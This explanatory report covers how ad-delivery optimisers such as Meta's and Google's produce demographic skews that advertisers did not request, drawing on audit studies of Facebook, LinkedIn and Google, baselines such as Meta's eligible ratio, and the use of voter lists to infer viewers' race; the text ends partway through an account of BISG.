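# Discrimination that ad and ranking optimisers produce against their users' stated intent

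## How an ad platform decides who sees an ad

Ad delivery is how an online platform chooses which of the people an advertiser has targeted will see an ad. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran job ads on Facebook with identical targeting, and the ads reached very different audiences. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

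Such a difference between the make-up of the people who saw an ad and a stated baseline is called a skew. Calling it a skew doesn't imply that it is unlawful or unfair. In this example, the ads serve as baselines for one another because they all had the same eligible audience. The delivery optimiser, the software that chose who saw each ad, predicts how people will respond to each ad and bids accordingly. The advertiser's stated intent is the recorded request, which one can usually find in the targeting, the chosen objective, the platform's policies or the contract.

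### What the advertiser decides

Ali and colleagues divide how an ad platform works into two phases, ad creation and ad delivery. In the creation phase, the advertiser supplies the content (a headline, text, an image or video, and usually a link), selects an audience, and says how much it will pay. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was itself called Facebook until 2021, organises these choices into three levels. A campaign has an objective, such as traffic to a website. Each campaign contains one or more ad sets, which Meta's *Ad Set* reference page defines as groups of ads that share a budget, schedule, bid settings and targeting. The ads themselves hold the content. Meta reviews each ad against its policies before delivering it.

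An advertiser can choose an audience as wide as every adult in the United States, or a very narrow one. In 2019 Facebook let advertisers select users by age, gender and location, by more than 1,000 predefined attributes, and by hundreds of thousands of free-form ones. Advertisers could upload a list of names, addresses or phone numbers, which Facebook matched to accounts to make a custom audience. They could also ask for a "lookalike" audience of other users who resembled the people on such a list.

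Advertisers can no longer use many of these targeting options when advertising homes, jobs or financial products to people in the United States, Canada or Europe. Under the rules in Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, as of May 2026, they must target all genders and, except for some European credit ads, everyone aged 18 and over. They cannot select ZIP codes, target a radius of less than 15 miles around an American address, exclude people by interest or location, or use lookalike audiences. They can still use uploaded customer lists that Meta deems eligible.

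An employer who wants a balanced audience therefore cannot misuse a gender setting. But the compulsory "all genders" setting only makes men and women eligible to see the ad, and does not control the proportions in which Meta shows it to them. In these categories, Meta also blocks bid multipliers, a limited-access feature for varying bids within a single audience. An employer might otherwise have used them to bid more for whichever group the ad was not reaching.

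### One ad slot, from page load to impression

Delivery begins when somebody opens the app. As the person scrolls, they reach places in the feed where an ad can go, called ad slots. For each slot, the platform holds an auction among all the active ads whose audience includes that person. A campaign is therefore a long series of small auctions across many slots and people, some won and some lost, although it looks like one purchase to the advertiser.

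Platforms sometimes disregard a bid for an eligible ad to avoid showing a person the same advertiser's ads in quick succession. They also spread an advertiser's budget over the period the advertiser has chosen, and this affects which auctions an ad enters. Ali and colleagues note that the platforms document these mechanisms poorly.

The ad with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give Meta's formula as follows:

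**Total Value = Bid × Estimated Action Rate + Ad Quality**

The bid is the price the advertiser offers for the result it wants, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this person is to produce that result. Multiplying the two gives an expected price per showing, so ads that seek different results can compete for the same slot. The last term is a score for the quality of the ad's content, such as its image and text.

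In an example with invented numbers, two ads compete for a slot, and Meta gives each a quality score worth half a cent. A furniture shop bids $2.00 for a click, and Meta puts the chance that this person clicks at 1%, so the ad's total value is $2.00 × 0.01 + $0.005, or 2.5 cents. A hospital recruiting nurses bids $1.00, but Meta puts the chance of a click at 3%, so its ad totals 3.5 cents and appears. The next person to open the app is also in both audiences, but Meta puts the chance that they click on the hospital's ad at 1%. The hospital's total drops to 1.5 cents and the furniture shop wins, even though the hospital has not changed its bid or its targeting.

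In 2019 documentation quoted by Ali and colleagues, Facebook said that the estimated action rate reflected how users in general engaged with an ad, while quality reflected how interesting a particular user would find it. Imana and colleagues instead place the individual prediction in the estimated action rate and treat quality as a property of the ad. Under both descriptions, the score depends partly on a prediction about the individual viewer.

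Meta counts one impression when the winning ad appears on the screen. Advertisers buy by auction by default, according to Meta's *Ad Account, Ad Campaigns* reference; the alternative is to reserve a quantity of advertising in advance. According to Meta's *Bidding* guide, the auction works the same way whether an advertiser creates the ad in Meta's own tools or through its programming interface. This matters for audits because researchers commonly create their test ads by program and need to be sure they are testing the auction ordinary advertisers use.

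### Who sets the three terms

Under automatic bidding, the advertiser sets a budget and Meta decides how much to bid for each person, raising the bid where necessary to get results. Meta's *Bid Strategy* guide lists the advertiser's lack of control over cost as a drawback of this option.

Meta groups its other options under the name "manual bidding". The advertiser can set a target for the average cost per result, a maximum bid, or a minimum return on the money spent. The name is a little misleading because with a maximum bid, for example, Meta still places each bid for the advertiser, up to that limit.

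Meta's software also produces the other two terms, which an advertiser can influence by changing the ad's picture or wording but cannot set. Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta's machine learning controls all three values in the formula and that the advertiser sees none of them. Meta also does not report how much it bid for a given person or how much it cost to reach them.

The advertiser's remaining role is to specify the result it wants. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, the company combines the bid strategy, the bid amount and the probability of that result into an "effective bid", so that the ad wins auctions only where the result is likely. Who sees the ad therefore depends on which result the advertiser has specified.

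### Objectives, and what each one asks for

An advertiser on Meta first chooses a broad campaign objective, then a more exact optimisation goal for the ad set. If the advertiser doesn't choose a goal, Meta fills in the one that goes with the objective. Meta states that it uses the goal "to decide which people get your ad".

Facebook's names for ad objectives have changed since 2019. Ali and colleagues found three families of objectives (awareness, consideration and conversion) and ran most of their ads under consideration, with traffic as the objective and link clicks as the optimisation goal. Meta (2021) then announced that it would reduce its eleven objectives to six because advertisers did not understand which one to choose. The six, which are still current, are awareness, traffic, engagement, leads, app promotion and sales. Conversion is no longer an objective but is still an optimisation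 goal, and an advertiser who wants purchases would now start with the sales objective.

Meta's *Ad Set* page defines each goal in a line. The ones that matter most for job and housing ads are these:

| What the advertiser wants | Optimisation goal | What the optimiser pursues |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Impressions | As many showings as possible |
| Awareness | Reach | As many different people as possible |
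| Traffic | Link clicks | People more likely to click the link |
| Traffic | Landing page views | People most likely to click and load the page |
| Conversion | Offsite conversions | People more likely to complete an action on the advertiser's site |

An advertiser who chooses either of the two awareness goals is asking Meta only to show people the ad. (Meta recently merged these goals into one setting, with a control for how often each person sees the ad.) For every other goal, Meta must predict how each person will behave. An employer who chooses the traffic goal is asking Meta to find people who will click, without indicating who could do the job or would apply for it. A conversion goal gives Meta a better indication of who would apply if the employer can report completed applications back to it.

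The measured skew of an ad's delivery also depends on whether it is calculated from impressions or reach. Meta defines impressions as the number of times an ad was on screen, and reach as the number of people who saw it at least once. Suppose an ad makes 500 impressions on 400 different men and 500 on 250 different women, who see it twice each. Its delivery is even by impressions but 62% male by reach. Ali and colleagues calculated their percentages from reach, whereas the 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice uses impressions, so figures from the two are not directly comparable.

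### Discriminatory targeting and skewed delivery

Ali and colleagues point out that, up to 2019, researchers and journalists studying discrimination in online ads had focused far more on targeting than on delivery. In October 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories, aimed it at house hunters, and excluded everyone whose "ethnic affinity" Facebook labelled African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic. Facebook approved the ad within 15 minutes, according to ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*. US federal law forbids housing and job ads that indicate a racial preference.

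Facebook replied that its policies already prohibited discriminatory use of the targeting options, and that exclusion had legitimate purposes. An advertiser might leave the Hispanic affinity group out of an English-language campaign to compare its results with those of a Spanish one. Facebook also said that an affinity was not a race. It did not ask members for their race, and it assigned affinities based on the pages and posts they had liked or engaged with.

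ProPublica clarified that its test ad was not for housing itself and had only run in the housing categories, though later accounts often call it a housing ad. The test therefore showed that Facebook's checks would let such an exclusion through, but not how many landlords had used one. Within weeks, Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook would suspend ethnic-affinity targeting for ads offering housing, employment or credit and would require advertisers to commit not to discriminate. According to The Markup's *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?* (2021), the company has long held that advertisers, not Facebook, are responsible for complying with civil rights law.

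That position is somewhat plausible for discriminatory targeting, where somebody ticked a box to exclude a group and an investigator can read the exclusion in the ad's settings. But the lumber and cashier ads had neutral, identical settings, and the skew arose after the advertiser had finished making choices. Facebook makes the same distinction. In a 2020 overview that Social Media Today summarised, the company explained that advertisers' targeting determines who is eligible to see an ad and that the auction then takes over.

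A ban on targeting options therefore cannot by itself prevent skewed delivery. If anything, it leaves more of the selection to the optimiser, because an employer who can no longer narrow the audience by age, gender or ZIP code gives it a larger pool of people to choose from. Ali and colleagues likewise warn regulators that stopping individual advertisers from discriminating in their targeting is not enough.

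### What the advertiser can see afterwards

Meta gives advertisers running reports on impressions, reach, clicks and spending, which they can break down in several ways. The June 2026 list in Meta's *Insights API Breakdowns* includes age, gender, country, region, type of device, position on the page and hour of the day. It also includes the 210 "designated market areas" into which the research firm Nielsen divides the United States to measure television audiences. An employer that checks the breakdown by gender can discover that 85% of the people who saw its ad were women.

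The figures have limits that matter to an auditor. Meta describes all breakdown values as estimates, and people who list no gender appear as "not specified". Advertisers can break results down by age and gender together, but the list of permitted combinations does not pair region with either. Meta calculates reach by market area from a sample, in which small areas may be missing or scaled up, and it advises advertisers to check impressions too.

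The breakdowns also cover only the people the ad reached. They include no comparable data on eligible people who weren't shown the ad, and no reason for the outcome. If a report shows 85% women, the platform could have predicted a high click rate for women, other advertisers could have competed heavily for men, or the eligible audience could have been mostly female.

Meta's reports do not break down an ad's audience by race, so an employer that suspects a racial skew in its campaign cannot confirm it from them. Ali and colleagues had to infer the racial make-up of their audiences from the market areas where the ads appeared. Imana and colleagues describe how Meta infers users' race from surnames and ZIP codes to comply with the 2022 settlement, but Meta does not offer advertisers a breakdown based on those estimates.

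## How optimisation produces a skew that nobody requested

An ad platform can deliver an ad unevenly even when the advertiser wants balance and the software has no rule that favours anyone. In 2024 a US state agency used Google Search ads to promote a website for people starting a business, and wanted to reach men and women in equal numbers. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) found that the ads went disproportionately to users Google had labelled male.

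Corpus and Koenecke name three main causes of such skews: predictions about who will find an ad relevant, competition among advertisers for the same groups, and real differences in how often groups respond to ads. Feedback is a fourth cause, because the people who see an ad early supply the data that determine who sees it later.

### Predictions learned from past behaviour

The estimated action rate is usually for someone who has never seen the ad, so the platform has to base it on how people responded to earlier ads. Ali and colleagues describe how platforms build profiles of users' interests and track which users respond to which ads. The platforms use this history to predict who is likely to be interested in a new ad, then steer it towards those people and others like them.

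When an ad for warehouse work first runs, nobody has clicked on it yet, so the software predicts who will click from how people responded to ads with similar words and pictures. If more men than women clicked on those, the software will tend to predict a higher click rate for men. It doesn't need to know anyone's gender, since the pages people follow and the ads they have clicked on carry much of the same information. A woman who wants warehouse work may get a low prediction because other people with similar records ignored such ads.

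Platforms also have their own reasons to give these predictions weight. *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who see dull or upsetting ads may stop browsing, which leaves the platform with fewer slots to sell. Partly for this reason, the auction rewards a high prediction, so the warehouse pays less to reach people who resemble past clickers than to reach everyone else.

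### One audience, two possible causes

A prediction of this kind can produce the same audience as competition from other advertisers. Suppose an ad bids $2 a click, and the platform predicts that 1.5% of men and 1.0% of women will click. Leaving ad quality aside, the ad's score is its bid times the predicted click rate, so it scores 3 cents for a man and 2 cents for a woman. If the best rival score in each auction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4 cents, the ad wins 75% of the auctions for men and 50% of those for women. Out of 1,000 auctions for each, it wins 750 and 500, so its audience is 60% male.

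Now suppose the platform predicts a click rate of 1.5% for everyone, but other advertisers are more eager to reach women, so the best rival score in women's auctions ranges up to 6 cents. The ad scores 3 cents in every auction. It again wins 75% of men's auctions and 50% of women's, so the audience is again 60% male.

| Cause of the skew | Viewer | Predicted click rate | Ad's score | Best rival score | Auctions won |
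|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower prediction for women | Men | 1.5% | 3 cents | 0 to 4 cents | 75% |
| Lower prediction for women | Women | 1.0% | 2 cents | 0 to 4 cents | 50% |
| Stronger rivals for women | Men | 1.5% | 3 cents | 0 to 4 cents | 75% |
| Stronger rivals for women | Women | 1.5% | 3 cents | 0 to 6 cents | 50% |

An advertiser who knows only that the audience was 60% male cannot tell which of the two causes produced the skew. Changing the bid would not help. Under either cause, the audience is 57% male at $3 a click, and at $4 the ad wins every auction and the skew disappears.

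Even the bill doesn't show the advertiser which cause is at work. If the winner pays just enough to beat the best rival, the advertiser pays an average of $1 per click for both men and women in either case. When rivals bid more for women, the ad loses the expensive auctions, so the advertiser never pays those higher prices. The most useful clue is how often each group clicks. If the platform's predictions are accurate, women who see the ad click less often than men when a lower prediction caused the skew, and equally often when rivals' higher bids caused it.

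### A careers ad in 191 countries

The best-known evidence that competition can skew delivery comes from Lambrecht and Tucker's *Algorithmic Bias?* (*Management Science*, 2019). They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Its ad was a picture with the words "Information about STEM careers". The site ran an identical Facebook campaign in each of 191 countries, targeting men and women aged 18 and over.

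The site initially offered at most 20 cents per click. At the end of each day, it paused any campaign that had reached more than 5,000 viewers. In 29 countries, most of them relatively wealthy, the ad had not reached that many people after a week, and the site raised its maximum bid there to as much as 60 cents.

Facebook showed the ad about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, or 28% more often to men. The gap was 15% among people aged 18 to 24, 34% among those aged 25 to 34, and 45% among those aged 35 to 44. Women who saw the ad tended to see it more times than men did, so the gap in people reached was wider than the gap in impressions.

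Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did, at 0.167% of impressions against 0.131%, and this was true in every age group. This is evidence against the explanation that Facebook's software had learned that women were less interested. Facebook also had plenty of women to show the ad to. Women made up 54% of its American users, and its advertising tool counted 33 million American women with an interest in science or engineering, against 26 million men.

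Lambrecht and Tucker also considered whether the software had learned local prejudice, perhaps from earlier campaigns in countries where few women have such careers. They compared the gap in reach with national figures on women's employment, girls' schooling, legal equality and income, and found no significant relationship. However, the data were thin, as the equality index covered only 42 countries and the researchers treated a country with no data as if it had not scored above the median. When they repeated the analysis using impressions instead of reach, the gap was significantly smaller in countries with more girls in secondary education, but larger in countries where more women worked. If the software had learned local prejudice, we would expect the schooling result but not the employment one. Prejudice is therefore an unconvincing general explanation, although this test cannot rule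 it out.

### Why women cost more to reach

Lambrecht and Tucker favour price as the explanation. At the time, Facebook suggested a bid for any audience an advertiser described, and the researchers collected these suggestions for each age group and gender in each country. The suggested bids averaged 45 cents per click. They were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, and the premium was largest for women aged 25 to 44.

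Lambrecht and Tucker trace the premium for showing ads to women to competition from retailers. In separate data from an online retailer of household and fashion goods, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to put something in their basket, and the difference was largest among younger customers. A click from a young woman is therefore worth more to such a retailer, which can afford to bid more for it. The careers site set the same maximum bid for everyone, so it loses more of its auctions for women, an effect Lambrecht and Tucker call "crowding out". The retailer has no interest in who sees job ads and may not know that it is competing with one.

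The prices the careers site paid may still be consistent with this, even though they averaged 12.086 cents per click for men and 12.087 cents for women. The study suggests that the site, which had set the same maximum for both, may have lost the more expensive auctions for women, like the ad in the worked example. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker said that such small price differences can add up, but a thousandth of a cent is too little to explain why more men saw the ad.

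The click rates are weaker evidence than they look because they describe only the people who saw the ad. If women's slots were more expensive, the ad would have won those auctions mainly when Facebook predicted that a woman was very likely to click, and those women would click more often than women in general. Women's high click rate therefore fits the price explanation, but it doesn't prove that the average woman on Facebook was as likely to click as the average man. Lambrecht and Tucker could not observe the auctions, and they describe their evidence on rivals' bids as "suggestive rather than conclusive".

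They then ran similar campaigns on three other services in the United States, spending between $100 and $181 on those for which they give a total. Men received more impressions on all of them:

- On Google's network of display ads, women received 36% of impressions and men 51%, with the rest going to people of unknown gender. Women clicked far more often (1.71% against 0.97%).
- On Instagram, women received only 14% of impressions. They clicked less often than men (0.27% against 0.59%), and each of their clicks cost $1.74 against $0.95, so prediction and price may both have contributed.
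- On Twitter, women received 44% of impressions. The spending works out at 59 cents per thousand impressions for women and 71 cents for men.

The Twitter figures show no sign of a premium for women, but they don't rule one out, because the advertiser paid per engagement, such as a click or a retweet, and only in the auctions it won.

Price can also affect groups other than women. Baumann and colleagues cite a campaign for US food benefits in which reaching Spanish speakers cost more than reaching English speakers. An agency with a fixed budget had to choose between reaching more Spanish speakers and reaching more people overall.

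### What happens when the budget rises

If women are more expensive to reach, they should make up a larger share of the people who see an ad when its budget is larger. Ali and colleagues tested this by running the same ad on Facebook with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, several times at each level. They ran the test once on all US users and once on audiences built from random phone numbers, to check that the result did not depend on one particular audience.

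The audience was more than 55% male at the lowest budgets and less than 45% male at the highest. The correlation between the budget and the male share was −0.88 for all US users and −0.73 for the phone-number audiences, where −1 means a perfect straight-line decline. Ali and colleagues suggest that the effect was stronger among all US users because a larger audience gives the optimiser more freedom to choose.

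Lambrecht and Tucker put men at 46% of Facebook's American users. The cheap campaigns reached a more male audience than that, while the most expensive ones came close to the site's make-up. A small employer could therefore end up with a more male audience than a large one that ran the same ad with the same targeting, because it had less money.

The budget almost certainly changed the audience in the experiment, because Ali and colleagues kept the ad and the targeting the same. The experiment is weaker evidence about why auctions for women were harder to win. Ali and colleagues attribute this to other advertisers' demand for women. But in the worked example, a higher bid reduces the skew by exactly the same amount whether rivals bid more for women or the platform predicts that women will click less. The case for the demand explanation also rests on Lambrecht and Tucker's data on suggested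 bids and click rates.

### When groups really do respond differently

The low predictions for women described so far could have been mistakes, and better software would remove any skew that mistakes cause. Baumann and colleagues show that better software would not remove the skew where one group really is more likely to respond, and that equal delivery then costs the platform money even if its predictions are perfect.

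Suppose that 48 out of 1,000 men and 10 out of 1,000 women would click on an ad, which is close to the average rates in one simulation, and that the platform knows who these people are. It shows the ad only to those 58 people. The audience is 83% male, even though the platform has made no errors. To reach equal numbers of men and women, the platform must either hide the ad from 38 men who would have clicked or show it to 38 women who won't. If a click earns 20 cents and the best alternative use of a slot earns 3 cents, hiding the ad from an interested man costs the platform 17 cents, and showing it to an uninterested woman costs 3 cents. Showing the ad to 38 uninterested women is therefore cheaper, but it still costs $1.14 and produces no extra clicks.

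Real platforms have only probabilities to work with. Baumann and colleagues write α for what a click on the ad earns, β for what the slot would earn otherwise, and *p* for the probability that the person clicks. Showing the ad earns α × *p* on average, so a platform that maximises its revenue shows the ad only when

***p* > β / α**

With the figures above, the threshold is 3/20, or 15%. This rule can produce a response-rate skew if fewer women than men have a click probability above the threshold, and a price skew if the threshold itself is higher for women. If other advertisers would pay 6 cents for a woman's slot, for example, she sees the ad only if her probability of clicking exceeds 30%.

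Baumann and colleagues simulated what it would cost a platform to balance ad delivery between men and women, using 1,000 of each and repeating each simulation 30 times. They kept men's average click probability at about 4.8% and lowered women's in steps from 4.8% to 0.5%. At the widest gap, showing the ad to equal shares of men and women cost the platform about 4% of its revenue from the simulated ad slots. A weaker requirement, that the ad reach equal shares of the men and women who would click on it, cost almost nothing but left most of the skew in place, because fewer women would click and so fewer needed to be shown the ad.

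When men and women were given the same click probabilities and only women's slots were made more expensive, the two requirements no longer conflicted, because equal delivery also gave interested women the same chance of seeing the ad as interested men. Equal delivery still cost the platform money, because the platform had to give up slots that other advertisers would have paid more for. An auditor who wants to know what equal delivery would achieve therefore needs to know the cause of the skew as well as its size.

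These percentages depend on click rates and prices that the researchers chose. Their model leaves out the workings of the auction and differences in price within each group, and they note that real costs could be lower because of the second omission. The argument does not depend on the exact figures. As long as the groups respond at different rates and the platform earns money from responses, equal delivery will usually reduce its revenue, but that loss does not show who could do a job or afford a flat.

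### Feedback from early delivery

Earlier delivery can itself produce differences in response. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes systems that learn only from the people they select. A lender's software gets repayment data only on loans the lender grants, and an ad platform likewise gets click data only on people it shows the ad to.

Suppose that men and women are equally likely to click, at a rate of 1.5%, but the platform has no earlier data. It shows the ad to 200 men and 200 women, and three men and two women click. The platform estimates a rate of 1.5% for men and 1.0% for women, and this one-click difference makes the audience 60% male in the auctions of the worked example. As more women see the ad, the estimate for women should improve. But there is about a 5% chance that none of the first 200 women clicks. If the platform then sets their rate at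 zero, the ad stops winning auctions for women, so the platform collects no more data that could correct the mistake.

Feedback can also carry over from one campaign to the next, because a person's record of past clicks depends partly on what the platform showed them. A woman who has rarely seen ads for technical jobs will have few clicks on them, so the platform may predict that she is unlikely to click on the next employer's ad as well. Baumann adds that delivery may change people's interests themselves, not just the record of them, and that people whom a system serves badly may stop using it and so disappear from its data.

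Not every small skew grows without limit. Baumann notes that feedback often brings a system to a stable state, and in the example above, more data would usually shrink the error. Feedback within a single campaign also can't explain all the skew that researchers have measured. When Ali and colleagues compared ads with different content, the audiences differed from the start of delivery, before users could respond, so those skews must have come from predictions Facebook had already made.

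The clearest field evidence on feedback within a campaign comes from search ads. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney reported that Google searches for typically Black names were more likely to bring up ads for background checks than searches for typically white names. In *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) tested whether Google's learning process could contribute to such a pattern. They set up 865 campaigns, each aimed at searches for one full name that combined a first name typical of Black or white Americans with a common surname. All the campaigns used the same ad for federal government jobs and ran during the same six weeks in 2019.

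Google gives each search ad a quality score, which depends heavily on how often it expects people to click, and may stop showing an ad that scores badly. It needs some impressions before it can calculate the score. In this experiment, Google rated the ad as low quality whenever it had enough data to rate it. By the end, it had scored 74% of the campaigns for Black names and 95% of those for white names, and 22% of the campaigns for Black names were still eligible to appear, compared with 11% of those for white names.

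This difference came from how often people searched for a name. Individual Black names are rarer, so Google took longer to learn that the ad was performing badly. Once Lambrecht and Tucker took search volume into account, the difference between Black and white names was no longer statistically significant. Click rates could not account for it, since they averaged 0.53% for Black names and 0.56% for white ones, and rivals' bids explained only a small part.

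They argue that this puts a heavier burden on small groups. If Google needs to show a poor ad to a group 100 times before rejecting it, that is one showing for every three people in a group of 300, but one for every 30 people in a group of 3,000.

The experiment shows that campaigns for rarer names stayed eligible for longer, but not that people searching for Black names saw the ad more often. Campaigns for white names received an average of 88 impressions and those for Black names 13, while Google's rough estimates put average monthly searches at about 13,000 per white name and 4,600 per Black name. On those figures, the ad appeared in a larger share of searches for white names over the six weeks. The 22% also includes many campaigns that never appeared. Without such campaigns, the figures were 19% and 11%.

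Whether slow learning harms a group depends on the ad. It keeps a background-check ad running longer beside a job applicant's name, but it also keeps a useful ad running longer when few people click on it. Lambrecht and Tucker found an example of the second case when they placed an ad about employment discrimination beside searches about discrimination against particular religious groups. Within a day, Google had marked the campaigns for "discrimination Jewish" and "discrimination Muslim" as low quality, after 18 and 20 impressions. Campaigns for groups such as Catholics and Mormons had received at most two impressions each and remained eligible. The ad linked to official information about employment law, and it disappeared first from the searches where people were looking for that information most.

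## Setting the baseline and building an audience of known make-up

If 45% of the people who saw an ad were men, whether the ad was skewed depends on what share would have been men if the platform had favoured nobody. An auditor has to set this baseline before running any ads. There are several defensible ways to set it, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same ad.

### Candidate baselines

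Suppose an auditor uploads a list of 10,000 men and 10,000 women as a custom audience. The simplest baseline is the list itself, which is 50% male. The matched accounts are a better baseline, because the ad can only reach people whose accounts the platform finds. If it finds accounts for more of the women, even a random choice of viewers would be mostly female. The matched people who open the app while the ad is running would be a better baseline still, since nobody else can see the ad.

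For job ads, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, narrow the group further, to people who are online during the campaign and qualified for the job. US law lets employers prefer qualified candidates, so a platform could defend a skew by saying that it had shown the ad to qualified people. An outsider cannot observe this group, because only the platform knows who was online and whom its software considers qualified. Imana and colleagues therefore run two ads for similar jobs at the same time and to the same audience. The right baseline is unknown but the same for both ads, so it cannot explain a difference in who sees them.

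Meta's 2022 settlement with the Justice Department uses a baseline called the eligible ratio. The eligible people are those who fit an ad's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. For each demographic group:

**Eligible ratio = ad impressions that went to the group's eligible members ÷ ad impressions that went to all eligible people**

This gives more weight to heavy users. If an audience consisted of one man who saw 300 ads in the month and one woman who saw 100, its eligible ratio would be 75% male. This weighting is reasonable up to a point, because an ad placed in slots at random would get about that mix of impressions. According to Imana and colleagues' 2025 evaluation of Meta's system, the company uses a sample of the eligible audience, with a target of 6,000 users.

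An advertiser can also choose a baseline that ignores the platform's membership. The state agency that advertised on Google aimed for equal numbers of men and women because the state's population is half male and half female. Corpus and Koenecke point out that an advertiser could instead ask the local community what mix it would prefer.

| Baseline | Who counts | Can an outside auditor measure it? |
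|---|---|---|
| Uploaded list | Everyone on the list | Yes |
| Matched accounts | People on the list who have an account | Roughly, if the platform reports audience sizes |
| People online | Matched people who use the platform during the run | No |
| Qualified people | People online who are qualified for the job | No |
| Eligible ratio | People who fit the targeting, weighted by the ads they saw in the past 30 days | Only by indirect estimate |
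| Local population | Residents, whether or not they use the platform | Yes, from official statistics |

### How the choice changes the verdict

In the 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues uploaded lists with equal numbers of men and women, and of Black and white people. They estimated that Meta's eligible ratios for these lists were 45% men and 42% Black. If men received 45% of an ad's impressions, their share would match the eligible ratio but be five percentage points below their share of the uploaded list. For race, the two baselines were eight points apart.

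Imana and colleagues made this estimate indirectly, by averaging the delivery of all the test ads that Meta's system had adjusted. They assumed that the system was steering those ads towards the eligible ratio. If it consistently overshot or undershot that ratio, the estimate would be wrong by the same amount. As a check, they uploaded each group separately and took the midpoint of the range Meta gave for the size of the resulting audience. By this measure, the matched accounts were 45% male and 43% Black, which supports the estimate and suggests that the imbalance arose mostly when Meta matched the lists to accounts.

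The choice of baseline can also reverse the direction of a measured skew. In one version of the state agency's campaign, Google set bids to get as many clicks as possible. Of the impressions that went to people with a gender label, 55% went to men. Measured against the state's population, delivery skewed towards men. But Corpus and Koenecke also cite an estimate from SimilarWeb, a marketing platform, that 58% of users are male. If that is true of people searching in the state, the same delivery skewed slightly towards women.

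An auditor who wants to know what the platform's software did should use the narrowest baseline available, because broader ones also pick up differences in who has an account and who spends time online. The agency, by contrast, cared about women missing its ad even if the reason was that they rarely used Google. The eligible ratio is closer to the narrow baselines because it takes each group's use of the platform as given. A group that seldom opens Facebook can therefore see very few housing ads and still receive its full share.

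### Reading race off a location report

To measure delivery against any of these baselines, an auditor must know who saw the ad. Facebook reports viewers' gender but not their race, and LinkedIn reports neither. Both report location, so an auditor can build an audience in which the missing attribute can be inferred from location.

Ali and colleagues started with North Carolina's public voter records, which give each voter's name, address and race, and often a phone number. They divided six of the state's media markets into two sets, with Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham in the first and Charlotte, Greensboro and two others in the second. They took 400,000 white voters from the first set and 400,000 Black voters from the second, and uploaded them as one custom audience. If Facebook reported that a viewer was in Raleigh–Durham, they could infer that the viewer was white, because they had uploaded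 no Black voters from there.

People in different places may see different ads for reasons unrelated to race, which is a weakness of this arrangement. Ali and colleagues therefore built a second audience with the regions swapped, using 400,000 Black voters from the first set of markets and 400,000 white voters from the second. Nobody was in both audiences.

To see why swapping helps, suppose an ad reaches 12% of people in the first set of markets and 8% in the second, whatever their race. If the original audience has 10,000 white voters from the first set and 10,000 Black voters from the second, the ad reaches 1,200 white voters and 800 Black voters, so its audience appears to be 60% white. In the swapped audience, it reaches 800 white voters and 1,200 Black voters, or 40% white. Combining the two gives the correct figure of 50%. If an ad reaches a mostly white audience in both versions,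 geography alone cannot be the reason.

In 2021, Imana and colleagues used the same method to measure the gender of an ad's viewers on LinkedIn, which reports the counties where an ad appeared. They built six audiences, each with men from one half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other, and swapped the halves in three of them. Having several equivalent audiences let them use new people for each test, so clicks on one ad did not affect who saw the next.

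Swapping costs money because it doubles the number of ads. In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues skipped it for this reason and because earlier work on education ads had found similar results with and without it. The racial shares they measured could therefore include some regional effect, although this matters less when they compare the same ad with and without Meta's adjustments.

The method also restricts whom an auditor can study. Only a few US states include race in their public voter records, and people who have not registered to vote do not appear in them.

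### How many people match, and how many get lost

Where match rates are available, platforms find accounts for fewer than half of the people on the lists. Ali and colleagues uploaded random phone numbers for tests that did not involve race and voter lists for tests that did. The table compares their lists with those Imana and colleagues used in 2021.

| Platform and year | What the researchers uploaded | Share matched |
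|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2019 | 20 lists of 1 million random North American phone numbers | About 22% |
| Facebook, 2019 | Two audiences of 800,000 voters and one of about 1.8 million | Not reported by Facebook |
| LinkedIn, 2021 | Six audiences of about 791,000 to 955,000 voters | 11.6% to 12.5% |
| Facebook, 2021 | The same voters, with ZIP codes added | Not reported by Facebook |

On LinkedIn, this left roughly 98,000 to 113,000 accounts in each audience, enough for a campaign of a few thousand impressions. A low match rate does no harm if it is equally low for every group, but an unequal rate skews the audience, and a single figure for the whole audience cannot reveal the difference. Swapping regions does not help, because if a platform finds accounts for more white voters than Black voters, both versions of the audience lean white. An auditor can upload each group separately, as in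 the 2025 evaluation, or compare two ads that share the same imbalance.

The details in the uploaded list matter too. Imana and colleagues supplied only first and last names for LinkedIn, but added ZIP codes for Facebook because its upload tool displayed a warning that names alone would match too few people. Matching on names alone could also match the wrong person. If a man on the list shared his name with a LinkedIn member in one of the "women's" counties, the auditor would count that member as a woman.

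In the 2019 study, about 10% of delivery went to people outside the chosen markets, so Ali and colleagues could not infer their race. These people may have been travelling, or may have moved since they registered to vote. If 60% of the viewers inside the markets were white, the figure for the whole audience would be between 54%, if everyone outside were Black, and 64%, if everyone outside were white. Ali and colleagues found that the share of viewers outside the markets stayed about the same whatever they advertised, so it is less of a problem for comparing ads than for estimating the exact make-up of one ad's audience.

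### Inferring race from a surname and an address

Where voter records do not include race, an auditor can estimate it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers and regulators have also used to look for racial disparities in lending, health care and tax audits. For a person with surname *s* who lives in area *g*, the probability of belonging to racial group *r* is proportional to

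**P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*)**

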